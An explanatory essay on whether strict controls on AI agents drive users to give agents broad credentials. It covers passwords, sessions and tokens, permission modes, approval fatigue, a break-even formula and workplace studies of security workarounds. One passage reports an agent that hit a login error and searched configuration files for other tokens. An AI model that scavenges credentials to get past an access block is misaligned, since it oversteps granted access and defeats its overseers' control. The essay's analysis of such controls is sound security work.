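# Do strict AI agent controls lead users to hand over broad credentials?

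## How agents get access, and what users do when access is restricted

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as reading mail, running commands, filling in forms or making payments. Its language model writes a request as text, such as a search for every message containing the word "invoice". Ordinary software sends the request to the mail server and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop, which may repeat many times before the agent acts or answers.

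The mail server answers only requests that carry a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, logged-in session, key or token. Someone therefore has to give the agent one. Organisations try to control which credential it gets, and what it does with it, through narrow grants of access, approval requests and bans. These controls may backfire if people who can't get their work done under them give the agent a credential far more powerful than the task needs.

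Suppose an accounts clerk wants an agent to match incoming invoices against purchase orders. The invoices arrive in a mailbox that the whole accounts team shares. The company has an approved connector, which is software that links an agent to the mail system on terms an administrator sets. The clerk would have to wait three weeks for the connector, but the agent could use the clerk's own login today.

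Real connectors also involve waits like the invented clerk's. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* covers a connector between Microsoft's office software and Claude, Anthropic's AI system. On company plans, an owner of the company's Claude account must approve the connector first, followed by an administrator with the highest rights over the company's Microsoft accounts. For one type of corporate installation, Anthropic also requires the company to register an application with Microsoft and then wait, typically two or three business days, to join a list of permitted customers. These steps don't add up to the three weeks in the example, where the rest of the wait comes from the company's own review queue.

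### Four kinds of credential

The clerk could give the agent any of four things, and they differ a good deal in what happens if something goes wrong.

| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | Can the owner revoke it alone? | Whose name the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Everything the person can do in the account | Until someone changes it | No; a new password cuts off everyone who relied on the old one | The person's |
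| Logged-in browser session | Nearly everything the person can do on that site | Until logout or expiry, from minutes to months | Usually, by ending that session | The person's |
| API key | Often everything the service offers to other programs | Often until someone deletes it | Yes, if nothing else uses the same key | The key's or the account's, whoever used it |
| Scoped token | The actions and data on its list | Often about an hour, with automatic renewal | Yes | The person's, sometimes with the application's |

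The case against giving passwords to outside programs predates AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard behind many scoped tokens, lists several problems with the practice. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It also gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit how long that access lasts or which data it covers. A break-in at any such program exposes everything the password protects.

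OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope (the list of actions and data that a credential permits) and a particular lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. That server then issues a token to the printing service, which never sees her password. Agents can also use OAuth, which is the main way of authorising access in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

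An API key is a long string that a program presents when it calls a service. Some services let the owner restrict a key, but many keys give full access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, points out that anyone who finds a key can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is presenting it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

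The browser session is the easiest of the four to overlook, because nobody has to copy anything. After a user logs in, the website leaves a small file in the browser that stands in for the password, and an agent that controls the browser can use it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permission policy covered. But agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

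If an agent uses a clerk's password to read four thousand messages overnight, the logs show the clerk reading them. A scoped token helps only partly. According to Anthropic, the employer's audit log records the time, user, operation and item for each call the Microsoft connector makes, so the clerk's name still appears. Emails the agent sends are labeled as its work, but changes it makes to files and calendars are not.

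### Least privilege

Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, under which a credential should grant only the access a task needs. For the clerk, that would mean permission to read one shared mailbox and the list of purchase orders, and to write to one spreadsheet, until the matching is done. A broad credential, such as an administrator key or the clerk's full login, permits far more.

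Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs, whose designers know in advance which files they will open. An agent processing an invoice may need a contract the invoice refers to, in a folder that nobody thought to give it access to. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. In November 2026, NIST's web page for the resulting project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for super intelligence), still listed the project as soliciting comments, so companies are writing their rules without finished guidance from it.

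They also depend on what the service offers them. The Microsoft connector's permission for shared mailboxes is read-only, which suits the clerk, but it covers every shared mailbox the clerk can open. The company also can't limit the connector to chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, because the underlying search covers the whole organisation. In the corporate installation that Anthropic describes, an administrator who clicks "Accept" approves the full list of permissions for every user, including sending mail and changing files. An administrator who wants to allow only reading has to accept everything and then revoke the rest. A clerk who waits three weeks for approved access may therefore get a credential that is safer than a password but still much broader than the job requires.

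### Permission settings

The agent's own software also has settings, separate from the credential, that determine when it must stop and get the user's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has most of the commonly used types, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents. In manual mode, the user sees a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions, from a single test command to any command at all, run without further prompts. Under automated review, a second model checks proposed actions and allows them, blocks them or prompts the user. Current versions of Claude Code start in this mode by default in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. Bypass mode turns off all prompts except those for a few especially destructive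 commands. Anthropic advises users to use it only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, whether or not anyone approved the action.

Prompts, allow rules, automated review and bypass mode don't change what an agent's credentials allow it to do. If an agent holds an administrator key and asks before every step, one careless approval is enough to let it use that key. An agent in bypass mode can do little harm outside its sandbox if it has no credentials or network access. The number of prompts may therefore be a poor measure of how strict a company's controls are.

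Users may not know how strict their settings are. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they studied tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automated review that users could barely see or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, they saw the agent create an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval".

### Three responses to a strict regime

Discussions of "users getting round the controls" tend to run together three kinds of behaviour that carry quite different risks.

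Users may approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer many prompts, as a reason for building automated review. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts, but that figure alone does not show inattention, since a careful reader would also approve most of what a coding agent proposes. NIST compares the problem to attacks that flood a person's phone with login requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Approving without reading does not widen the agent's scope, and the prompts and records remain, but the company loses the human judgement that the prompts were meant to collect.

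Users may also grant broad standing permission inside the official tool, either by turning on bypass mode or by setting up blanket allow rules. Anthropic reports that many users of manual mode set up such rules for convenience, covering any shell command or any script in a general-purpose language such as Python. Both options let the agent do much more without a person's approval, but the company still manages the software and can respond. Claude Code, for example, suspends the broadest allow rules whenever automated review is on.

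People may also stop using the official tool. The clerk might paste a password into an agent, buy a personal API key, forward the invoices to a personal AI account, or run an agent in a browser where the mailbox is already open. With the password or the open browser, the agent can do nearly everything the clerk can do. The company's settings do not apply, and its logs record the agent's actions as the clerk's or not at all. NIST calls giving personal and work credentials to agents a "common pattern", based on public comments and conversations with people in the field, but gives no count.

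Users give an agent wider access when they grant it broad standing permission or leave the official tool, but not when they approve individual requests out of fatigue. Of these behaviors, only leaving the official tool prevents the company from seeing what the agent does. Evidence of approval fatigue therefore doesn't show that people hand over broad credentials, although writers on the subject readily treat it as if it did.

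Agents can also widen their own access without the user's decision. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it might use. An investigator who finds an agent using the wrong credential therefore has to establish whether the user supplied it or the agent found it.

### The displacement claim and its rivals

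Displacement occurs when tightening a control causes users to move from a controlled route to an uncontrolled one. Here, the controlled route is the sanctioned route, the officially approved way to give an agent the access a task needs. The displacement claim is that more of the same people, doing the same work, would give the agent a broad credential outside this route if it were tighter. A clerk sharing a login at a strict company does not by itself show displacement, because the clerk might have shared it under looser controls too. Even if displacement occurs, whether the control is a mistake depends on how many people move and how much worse their new arrangement is.

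NIST comes close to claiming that strict controls lead users to hand over broad credentials when it writes that, for consumers, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" or credential sharing will keep spreading. But that sentence is about consumers, not employees, and it reports a view widely held in the field, not a measurement. Elsewhere in the same post, NIST gives two other reasons, which can apply even without strict rules: a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running, and organisations are under pressure to deploy.

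At least three other causes could lead to the same shared login. First, there may be no approved way to give an agent access. If the clerk's company had never approved a connector, there would be no control to loosen, and the remedy would be to build a connector. Second, the service may not offer narrower access. If a supplier's website accepts only a username and password, an agent can't log in without them, whatever the company's policy. Third, people may take the quickest way whatever the rules, in which case the clerk would use the login even if the connector took an hour.

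The three-week wait falls between these cases. The clerk can't use the route today, but whether the wait counts as a control depends on its cause. If a security review causes the wait, a lighter review would shorten it, and the displacement claim applies. The claim doesn't apply if the cause is that the connector does not yet work with the company's mail system.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing and watching what people do. Suppose the company cuts the wait to a day and changes nothing else. If displacement was the cause, clerks who would have shared their logins will use the connector instead. If convenience was the cause, most will keep sharing them. If the cause was the lack of a narrow scope, broad credentials will cluster around the services that offer nothing narrower, in strict and lax companies alike, and will become rarer when a service adds a narrower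 option. If there was no approved route, sharing should drop when the first one opens, even if it is fairly demanding. Every test would benefit from a comparison group whose rules stayed the same, because the use of agents is growing quickly and almost any count of shared credentials may rise with it.

A survey showing that many employees give agents their passwords is consistent with all four explanations. Records from the official tool have a more serious flaw, because they omit people who stop using it. After a company tightens its rules, those records may show fewer risky actions whether users became more careful or switched to an unofficial tool. Identifying those who switched requires other data, such as unusual sign-ins at the mail server, new keys at outside services, or anonymous staff surveys. Some people who stop using the official tool, such as clerks who go back to matching invoices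 by hand, will not have switched to an unofficial one.

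## Models of when a tighter control raises total risk

The theory behind the displacement claim predates AI agents. Researchers developed it for passwords, browser warnings and office security rules, which concern how people handle their own access to computers. It applies only by analogy to a clerk who lends a login to an agent.

### A limited supply of effort

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The decision depended mainly on how compliance helped or burdened the employee, including burdens the employee only expected, and on how the employee thought it helped or harmed the company. The researchers proposed that each employee has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort to put into the employer's security. They argue that people comply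 until the effort required reaches a threshold, then comply less.

If they are right, the burden of a control depends on what else the company asks of its employees. A five-minute approval for an agent might be tolerable at a company that asks for little else, but too much at one with monthly password changes and three security courses a year. Employees who have had enough may also stop following a different control from the one that annoyed them. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) similarly argue in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* that frustration with burdensome rules discourages people from following even the easy ones.

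Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists, but they can't show how many minutes a day it is or whether it is the same for a nurse and an accountant.

### Who bears the effort and who bears the harm

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often rational. If an attack does harm H to each victim, and some advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the advice is worth Δp × H per year to the average user. It does more good than harm only if the yearly burden of following it is smaller than that.

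Security advice can be worth only a tiny amount of each user's time. Herley imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Spread over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. For phishing, he put total US losses at $60 million a year among 180 million adults online, or 33 cents each. At the minimum wage of the time, that was equivalent to 2.6 minutes of each person's time per year.

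Banks generally refunded the victims, so users mostly didn't lose even the 33 cents. This argument is separate from the one about tiny benefits and more relevant to employees. While some advice wastes everyone's time, other advice is worth following for society or a company but gives nothing to the person who has to do the work.

Using invented numbers, suppose that waiting for the approved connector means the accounts clerk must spend ten hours matching invoices by hand, worth $300, but avoids a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The rule is good for the company because the expected loss it avoids is $1,000, more than the $300 of labor. But the clerk has to find those ten hours before the month's accounts close, and would pay none of the $100,000. If s is the user's share of the harm, complying is worthwhile for the user only when its cost is below s × Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the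 probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. In this example, s would have to exceed 30%.

An employer can raise s by punishing violations, or by rewarding staff for keeping to the organisation's chosen level of risk, as Liu, Wang and Camp proposed with a "risk budget" in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*. *Validating an Agent-Based Model of Human Password Behavior* (Korbar, Blythe and colleagues, 2016) gives a stranger example, in which a security officer made executives use the same password for their work and benefits accounts, despite the standard rule against reusing passwords. The executives stopped sharing passwords with their assistants, presumably because the assistants could now have opened their benefits accounts too.

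Herley thought that much or even most of the advice was beneficial, but that the people giving it had treated users' time as free. He also complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed, so Δp is a guess. His loss figures describe consumers in the 2000s and can't be applied to companies that use agents. An employer also pays for its staff's time, whereas a bank doesn't pay for its customers' time, so the employer has more reason to count the effort.

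### Simulations of password policy

In *Measuring the Security Impacts of Password Policies Using Cognitive Behavioral Agent-Based Modeling*, Kothari, Blythe and colleagues (2015) tried to calculate when stricter password rules backfire. The "agents" in the title are simulated people, not AI agents. Each simulated user opens accounts, logs in, gradually forgets passwords and resets them.

The researchers gave these users a limited memory. The burden of a set of passwords depended on how many single-character changes separated them, so two near-identical passwords were little harder to remember than one. Once the burden passed a first threshold, normally 40, the user tried to reuse an old password for any new account. Past a second threshold, normally 60, the user wrote new passwords down. The model usually had 24 services, divided equally among weak, average, good and strong password rules.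 An attacker could break into an account directly, find a written password, or take a password from one service and try it at another. The researchers set the risk parameter for each attack at 0.25 and measured security as the chance that an account was safe, averaged over all services. They mostly changed one setting at a time and ran each version six times.

Security fell as simulated users had to manage more accounts, because they began to reuse passwords and write them down. Stricter password requirements had mixed effects. Looser requirements could help when users had good memories and broke few rules, because they could then remember more distinct passwords, and a theft at one service endangered fewer others. The strictest requirements tended to work best when users had poorer memories and already broke rules often, because they would reuse passwords anyway and were better off reusing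 strong ones.

That second result counts against citing the simulation as proof that strictness backfires. It makes sense if the damage comes from the extra rule-breaking that a stricter policy causes, because users who already break the rules can't be driven to start. A reused strong password also keeps some of the benefit of the strict rule, whereas a clerk who pastes a password into an agent gets none of the protection of a tightly limited connector.

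Security was fairly high when users readily wrote passwords down, fell when they were somewhat more reluctant, and rose again when they almost never did so. In the middle range, users memorised more passwords and coped by reusing them, which was less secure under these settings than writing them down. Kothari and colleagues suggest that an organisation more worried about reuse than about theft from a desk or wallet might give employees a card to write passwords on.

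The reliability of these results depends on assumptions that have little evidence behind them. Kothari and colleagues say their model can't support specific policy recommendations without further validation. Korbar and colleagues later compared a revised version with published data. Each simulated password served 4.26 accounts on average, against an expected 3.85, and users needed about 30 logins to learn their passwords, against a median of 36 in an experiment with people. The figures match fairly well, but where the researchers had no data for a setting, they had adjusted it until the results agreed with the published figures. The comparison also covered ordinary password habits and didn't test the prediction that matters here, which is what happens when an organisation changes its rules.

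Results can also change with how researchers model memory. In *Modeling Aggregate Security with User Agents that Employ Password Memorization Techniques*, Novak, Blythe and colleagues (2017) used the simulation to compare ordinary passwords with computer-generated phrases made of English words. The phrases did better under lax rules and lost their advantage as the rules tightened when memory burden was measured by character changes or by number of words, but they did significantly worse when the two measures were averaged. Researchers can use simulations like these to show that a stricter rule can reduce security and to find the assumptions on which that depends, but not to establish how often it happens.

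### A break-even rule

The central trade-off needs only a little algebra. Let b be the share of work that people do outside a control, r the expected loss per unit of work inside it, and R the expected loss per unit outside it. The total loss per unit of work is then:

(1 − b)r + bR

When a company tightens the control, the loss inside falls from r0 to r1, and the share of work outside goes from b0 to b1. If nobody changed route, the company would save r0 − r1 on each unit of work that was already inside, for a total saving of (1 − b0)(r0 − r1). Each unit that moves outside costs an extra R − r1. So, as long as R is larger than r1, tightening lowers the total loss only if:

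b1 − b0 < (1 − b0)(r0 − r1) / (R − r1)

In an example with invented numbers, clerks do 10% of their agent work outside the official tool. The expected loss per hundred invoices is $4 inside the tool and $20 outside it, and a stricter policy would cut the inside loss to $2. The share of work that can move outside before total loss rises is 0.9 × 2 / 18 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Before the change, the total loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or $5.60 per hundred invoices. If the outside share doubles to 20%, the total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, which is also $5.60, even though the company's official records would show that the loss rate inside the tool had halved.

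The limit depends heavily on how dangerous the outside route is. With the other invented numbers unchanged:

| Loss outside the control, per hundred invoices | Compared with the original loss inside | Rise in outside work that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1.5 times | 45 percentage points |
| $20 | 5 times | 10 percentage points |
| $100 | 25 times | 1.8 percentage points |

Even a perfect control could fail to reduce total risk. If the stricter policy cut the inside loss to zero and the outside loss were $20, a rise in outside work from 10% to 28% would cancel the whole gain.

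The rule simplifies by treating R as a single fixed number. The jobs that people move outside may be urgent or unusual, with a higher or lower risk than the jobs that were already there. The decision should depend on the risk of the jobs that move. Some workarounds are also fairly careful. Kirlappos and colleagues use "shadow security" for the substitutes that security-conscious employees devise when they think they can't follow the official policy. An organisation that assumes every workaround is reckless will overestimate R.

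The formula also leaves out effort. Beautement, Coles and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling the human and technological costs and benefits of USB memory stick security*, used data from a financial company to study a similar trade-off, between keeping information confidential and keeping it available to the people who need it. In the invoice example, if the stricter policy drove nobody away, the loss would fall from $5.60 to $3.80 per hundred invoices. But if the policy also added $3 of clerks' time per hundred invoices, the company would still be worse off. Clerks who give up on the agent and match invoices by hand also add this kind of cost, even though they create no security risk.

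### The case for strict enforcement

Strict controls can push users to riskier tools only if those tools are available. A company can manage its employees' laptops so that they can't install unapproved agents, block unapproved AI services on its network, refuse mail logins from unknown devices, and punish people who share passwords. If these measures keep b from rising, every reduction in r lowers the total loss, and the only remaining argument against strict controls is the effort they require.

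If the company in the example cuts outside work from 10% to 2% and leaves the official tool's rules alone, its loss falls from $5.60 to $4.32. If it then adopts the stricter policy and outside work stays at 2%, the loss falls to $2.36. A security manager may therefore be right to respond to complaints about workarounds by blocking the workarounds rather than relaxing the rule. This is most likely to work at banks and defence contractors that already control their employees' devices.

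Technical blocks leave gaps, such as personal phones, so employers also have to rely on sanctions. Studies of whether sanctions deter employees have had mixed results, but taken together they suggest that sanctions reduce violations somewhat. The size of the reduction depends on the setting and on how researchers measured it. Many of the studies are surveys in which employees report their own behaviour or intentions. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017), a meta-analysis of 25 quantitative studies of compliance with security policies, sorted 105 possible influences on compliance into 17 categories. It cites inconsistent findings as one reason for the analysis.

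Enforcement also has practical limits. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that monitoring everyone is expensive, that widespread rule-breaking leaves an organisation with too many people to discipline, and that unenforced sanctions don't deter people. This suggests that punishment works best when few people break the rule, since a company can't dismiss nearly all its clerks for sharing logins.

Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri (2022) reached a compatible conclusion in *Circumventing Circumvention*, using an economic model of employees who get round security controls. In the model, education and enforcement often worked better together than separately, unless circumvention was rampant. Organisations could also have reason to tolerate some circumvention even when education and enforcement were cheap. Like those of the password simulations, these results follow from the model's assumptions and include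 no estimate of how many employees would get round controls in practice.

Strict rules may also reduce the willingness to comply that they depend on. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about stress from security requirements that were burdensome, complex or ambiguous. Employees who reported more of this stress were more inclined to excuse conduct they would otherwise think wrong, which is called moral disengagement. This inclination was associated with greater susceptibility to deliberately violating policy. The clerk, for example, might reason that everyone shares logins and that the company has left no other way to do the job.

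The survey fits the displacement claim but can't establish it. People who already want to break a rule have a motive to call it burdensome, so making excuses for breaking the rule could be what leads them to complain about it. *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements* (D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues, 2018) repeated the work and found the same pattern among respondents recruited in a different way. That makes a fluke less likely but leaves the direction of cause open, and the researchers called for other measures of stress and more rigorous designs. A company could also reduce two of their three sources of stress, complexity and ambiguity, without giving anyone wider access.

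### What has to be measured

A company can use the break-even rule without knowing its losses in dollars. Dividing every loss by r0 leaves the limit unchanged, so two ratios can replace the dollar figures: how much safer the stricter control makes the work inside it, and how many times riskier the outside route is than work inside the original control. The company also needs to know the share of work done outside the control before and after the change.

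The first ratio is probably the easiest to estimate, since the company can run the same tasks under both policies and compare how often the agent does something harmful. The shares are harder to estimate because the official tool's records don't include outside work, and because general growth in the use of agents can look like displacement. Herley warns against using the worst case in place of the average when estimating R. He put the yearly chance of falling for phishing at 0.37%, which makes the harm to a victim about 270 times the average harm per user. A company that uses a catastrophic breach for R and an average loss for r will conclude that almost any displacement is intolerable.

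When nobody can estimate R, a company can still use the rule to find the break-even point. If outside work in the invented example had risen from 10% to 15%, the stricter policy would break even at an outside loss of $38 per hundred invoices, or 9.5 times the original loss inside. The company would then only have to judge whether a clerk's shared login is more or less than 9.5 times as risky as the old connector.

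## What interviews and workplace observation found about workarounds

The break-even rule uses the share of work that people do outside a control, but it doesn't explain why they go outside it. Researchers have interviewed employees and watched them work to find out why. Most of these studies concern people's own access to computers and apply to agents only by analogy. A few from 2025 and 2026 cover AI tools, and one deals directly with agents.

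In an early study, *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee blamed a rule that forced a new password every month for having to write them down.

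Adams and Sasse described a vicious circle in which employees get round a rule that doesn't fit their work, the security department concludes that employees are careless, and it brings in stricter rules that take even more effort to follow. This is close to the displacement claim, but Adams and Sasse inferred the circle from what people told them and did not watch it happen in a company. They also met an employee who used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong, a motive that a more convenient rule would not have removed.

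### From a slow request to a borrowed login

Kirlappos and colleagues based the views on enforcement described earlier on 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one large multinational. The interviewers asked what employees knew about a set of company policies and what their experience with them had been. Employees mentioned workarounds in their answers without being pressed to confess.

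All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 47 described situations in which following the rules slowed their work, and 38 said they sometimes made their own arrangements because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts while waiting for access. One described a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months, until he got his own access when he was about to leave.

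His position was much like that of the accounts clerk who faces a three-week wait for a connector. Interviews are good for establishing what people needed, what they tried first and why they gave up, but less good for explaining the delay itself. The employee who told the story partly blamed a gap in the company's IT service. If an understaffed help desk caused most of the four-month delay, the company could have shortened it without loosening any security check.

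Like delays, blocked tasks led to workarounds. Fifty-three participants said that a security mechanism had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had resorted to unapproved practices in response. One had learned from colleagues to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so it would get through the company's filter. He called this the "first trick" anyone taught him, which suggests that new staff may learn the workaround as they learn the job.

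Some workarounds were shadow security, because the employees added a protection of their own. Thirty-seven participants wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, then took some step to protect the paper. Another participant, who had no encrypted memory stick, moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. The researchers point out that deleted files can often be recovered, and wondered whether he knew this. An accounts clerk who gave an agent a login and told it to open only the invoice folder would be doing something similar. The clerk would mean this as a real precaution, but the agent could still do everything the login permits.

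Shadow security was also a team practice. Twenty-nine participants said their managers decided who could see which data, and 57 said teams worked out among themselves what security messages meant. None of the three managers in the sample had received security training. A company that looks for a few rogue individuals will therefore miss arrangements that a whole team considers normal and its manager has approved.

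These counts can't be generalised to the whole company. The researchers recruited through the staff newsletter, with the chief security officer's encouragement, took the first 120 people who replied, and paid each about $40. Employees with a grievance may have been quicker to volunteer, while those with the worst habits may have stayed away despite the promise of anonymity. Although 13 people (11%) mentioned borrowed accounts, the share of staff who borrowed them could be higher or lower, because some of the 13 were describing colleagues and the other 105 may not have brought the subject up. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015), a follow-up based on interviews at a different organisation, reports further examples. The behaviour therefore isn't peculiar to one employer, but how common it is remains unknown.

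### A formal procedure and a lighter one

Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, looked more closely at how people get permissions. He too used 118 interviews from a study of security compliance in one large company. Sasse worked on both projects, so these may well be the same interviews, and Bartsch's results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

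Seventy-five of the 118 people raised some problem with permissions. Bartsch counted 58 mentions of getting around permissions, 21 of them involving shared passwords, and warned that self-selection made such counts unrepresentative. The most common complaints about requesting access were the effort, the time it took, and not knowing whom to ask or what to ask for. Some people never made a request because they expected a long wait and had an easier alternative. A company that counts only the requests in its queue will therefore underestimate how many people need access. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, say that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems.

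Bartsch also compared two of the company's document-sharing systems. To get into a shared folder, an employee filled in a form that both the line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. To get into a SharePoint site, the employee clicked a link that sent an email to whoever ran the site. People complained far more about the folder procedure, but staff also got round the lighter SharePoint one, for example by emailing documents to colleagues instead of having the permissions changed. The people running the sites were often untrained, and overly generous permissions were one of the main problems.

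This is the closest any of these interviews come to comparing a stricter control with a looser one, and it only partly supports the displacement claim. The lighter procedure drew fewer complaints about delay, but workarounds continued, and some of the access it officially granted was excessive. The comparison is weak evidence because the two systems also differed in who ran them and how people used them.

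Across all systems, Bartsch found approvers who granted access without asking whether the person needed it. One described people who turned up with a form because "somebody told me I need this". If a company speeds up approval of agent connectors, its approvers could fall into the same habit. Staff would no longer have to share logins, but their connectors might permit nearly as much as a shared login does.

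### Roles that change faster than permissions

Interviews depend on people admitting what they do. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, reduced this problem by following clinicians at work. They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and consulted 19 security experts, technology executives and IT staff. Some of their examples are secondhand, taken from medical discussion lists and earlier publications.

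Researchers saw entire hospital units share one password for a medical device, with the password taped to the device. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that were supposed to log them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session would time out. A physician complained that a dictation system logged him out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. He estimated that he spent nearly 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day logging in. Nobody timed him, but a five-minute timeout could produce the roughly 90 logins a day, or one every nine minutes, that his estimate implies.

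When someone bypasses a session timeout, anyone who reaches the keyboard can act as the logged-in person, much as an agent could if a clerk left it an open browser session.

Koppel and colleagues also explain why hospitals struggle to give people exactly the access they need. Trainee doctors move to a different service every 30 days, so a hospital that limits each trainee to one service's records has to change every trainee's permissions that often. Even if it does so on time, a trainee whom colleagues consult about a former patient can no longer open that patient's record. An infectious disease specialist may also sit on the committee that reviews medication errors, and so need the pharmacy system and the nurses' records of the drugs they gave.

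In each case the permissions may have been right at first, but the person's work then changed. An agent's needs can change much faster than a trainee's, even from one invoice to the next. A company that requires a human decision for every change would have the hospital's problem many times a day. The analogy is limited, though, because a company can usually let an invoice wait, while a hospital may not be able to let a patient wait, so medical workarounds probably overstate what office workers would do for an agent.

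The hospital examples also show why the controls existed. A technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports for patients. In earlier research by Koppel, doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a computer still had another patient's record open. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds "the norm, rather than the exception", but they don't say what share of workers used them or how often the workarounds led to harm. They were looking for ingenious evasions, so it isn't surprising that they found many.

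### Workarounds where the rules are not especially strict

If strict rules were the main cause of workarounds, workarounds should be uncommon where employees have some freedom. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of a professional services firm in the Netherlands that gave its staff a fair amount of freedom. Employees could install software from outside the firm's app store if they typed in a justification, although under the policy they were supposed to use the firm's tools for work. The study examined shadow IT, meaning software or services that employees use for work without the organisation's approval, through 450 usable survey responses and interviews with 32 employees.

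Shadow IT was still common, with up to 63% of survey respondents reporting it, depending on the type of shadow IT and the kind of work. The 32 interviewees mentioned missing functions and habit more often than obstacles. Ten said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, and eight said they were used to a particular program. Five described getting around an obstacle, such as opening a blocked website on a phone, and four said a client required the software.

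Employees at the firm could get software approved through an online service desk, but they seldom used it. One manager said that approaching IT meant entering "a negotiation you need to win", because IT might say no while the client still needed the work. Apart from any delay, asking can leave employees worse off, because once refused they can no longer plead ignorance and have to drop the tool or knowingly break the rule. Even a quick approval process for agents might therefore attract few requests if employees expected most of them to be refused.

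Van Acken and colleagues sorted what people said into ten mindsets, four cautious and six risk-taking. Five interviewees showed "performance-driven rule bending", which means breaking a rule to meet a deadline. Five, possibly including some of the same people, reasoned that a tool must be safe because the team had used it for years without trouble. Six assumed that the firm's systems would catch anything dangerous and warn them. Looser rules might help the people with deadlines but would do nothing for the other two groups, who didn't think they were taking a risk. The researchers interviewed nobody from the IT department and didn't measure how much any mindset affects what people do.

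Account sharing can also be routine. In *'It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned'*, Wang, Faklaris and colleagues interviewed 23 members of work groups at a US university, where sharing accounts was officially unapproved but "normal and easy". If people share accounts because it is easy, giving them a faster way to get their own may do little to reduce sharing.

Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024), in *Beyond the Office Walls*, found clearer cases of restrictions leading people to work in less secure ways. They interviewed 20 people who worked remotely for all or part of the week. One said that employees who couldn't print work documents under the company's rules emailed them to their personal accounts and printed them from there. The restriction was presumably meant to keep documents under the company's control, but it led staff to put copies in accounts the company didn't control. Other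 participants reported sharing account passwords with co-workers and working on personal devices to get around restrictions.

By contrast, a participant in the same study whose employer had supplied a powerful computer saw no reason to use any other device, so he followed the rule without effort. Alromaih and colleagues argue that people compare their own idea of what is secure and workable with their employer's, and comply most readily where the two agree. But the researchers recorded many motives for workarounds, including slow IT support, convenience, dislike of being monitored, and a belief that the employer watches less closely at home. To encourage candour, they asked why "someone" might use a workaround, so it isn't always clear whether participants were describing their own conduct. The researchers also didn't check participants' accounts of company policy against the policies themselves.

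### Interviews with people who use AI at work

An outright ban is the strictest control a company can put on AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews about generative AI with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers did not allow it. Some had used it secretly, and three described using it on a personal laptop rather than company devices to protect themselves. Even some whose employers permitted it said they would use it "under the radar" if they had to. These statements bear more directly on the displacement claim than most interview evidence, because the same people say they would change how they access AI if the rule changed. But they are only predicting their own behaviour, and they may have more to gain than most employees, since AI can spare them laborious steps that sighted colleagues don't face.

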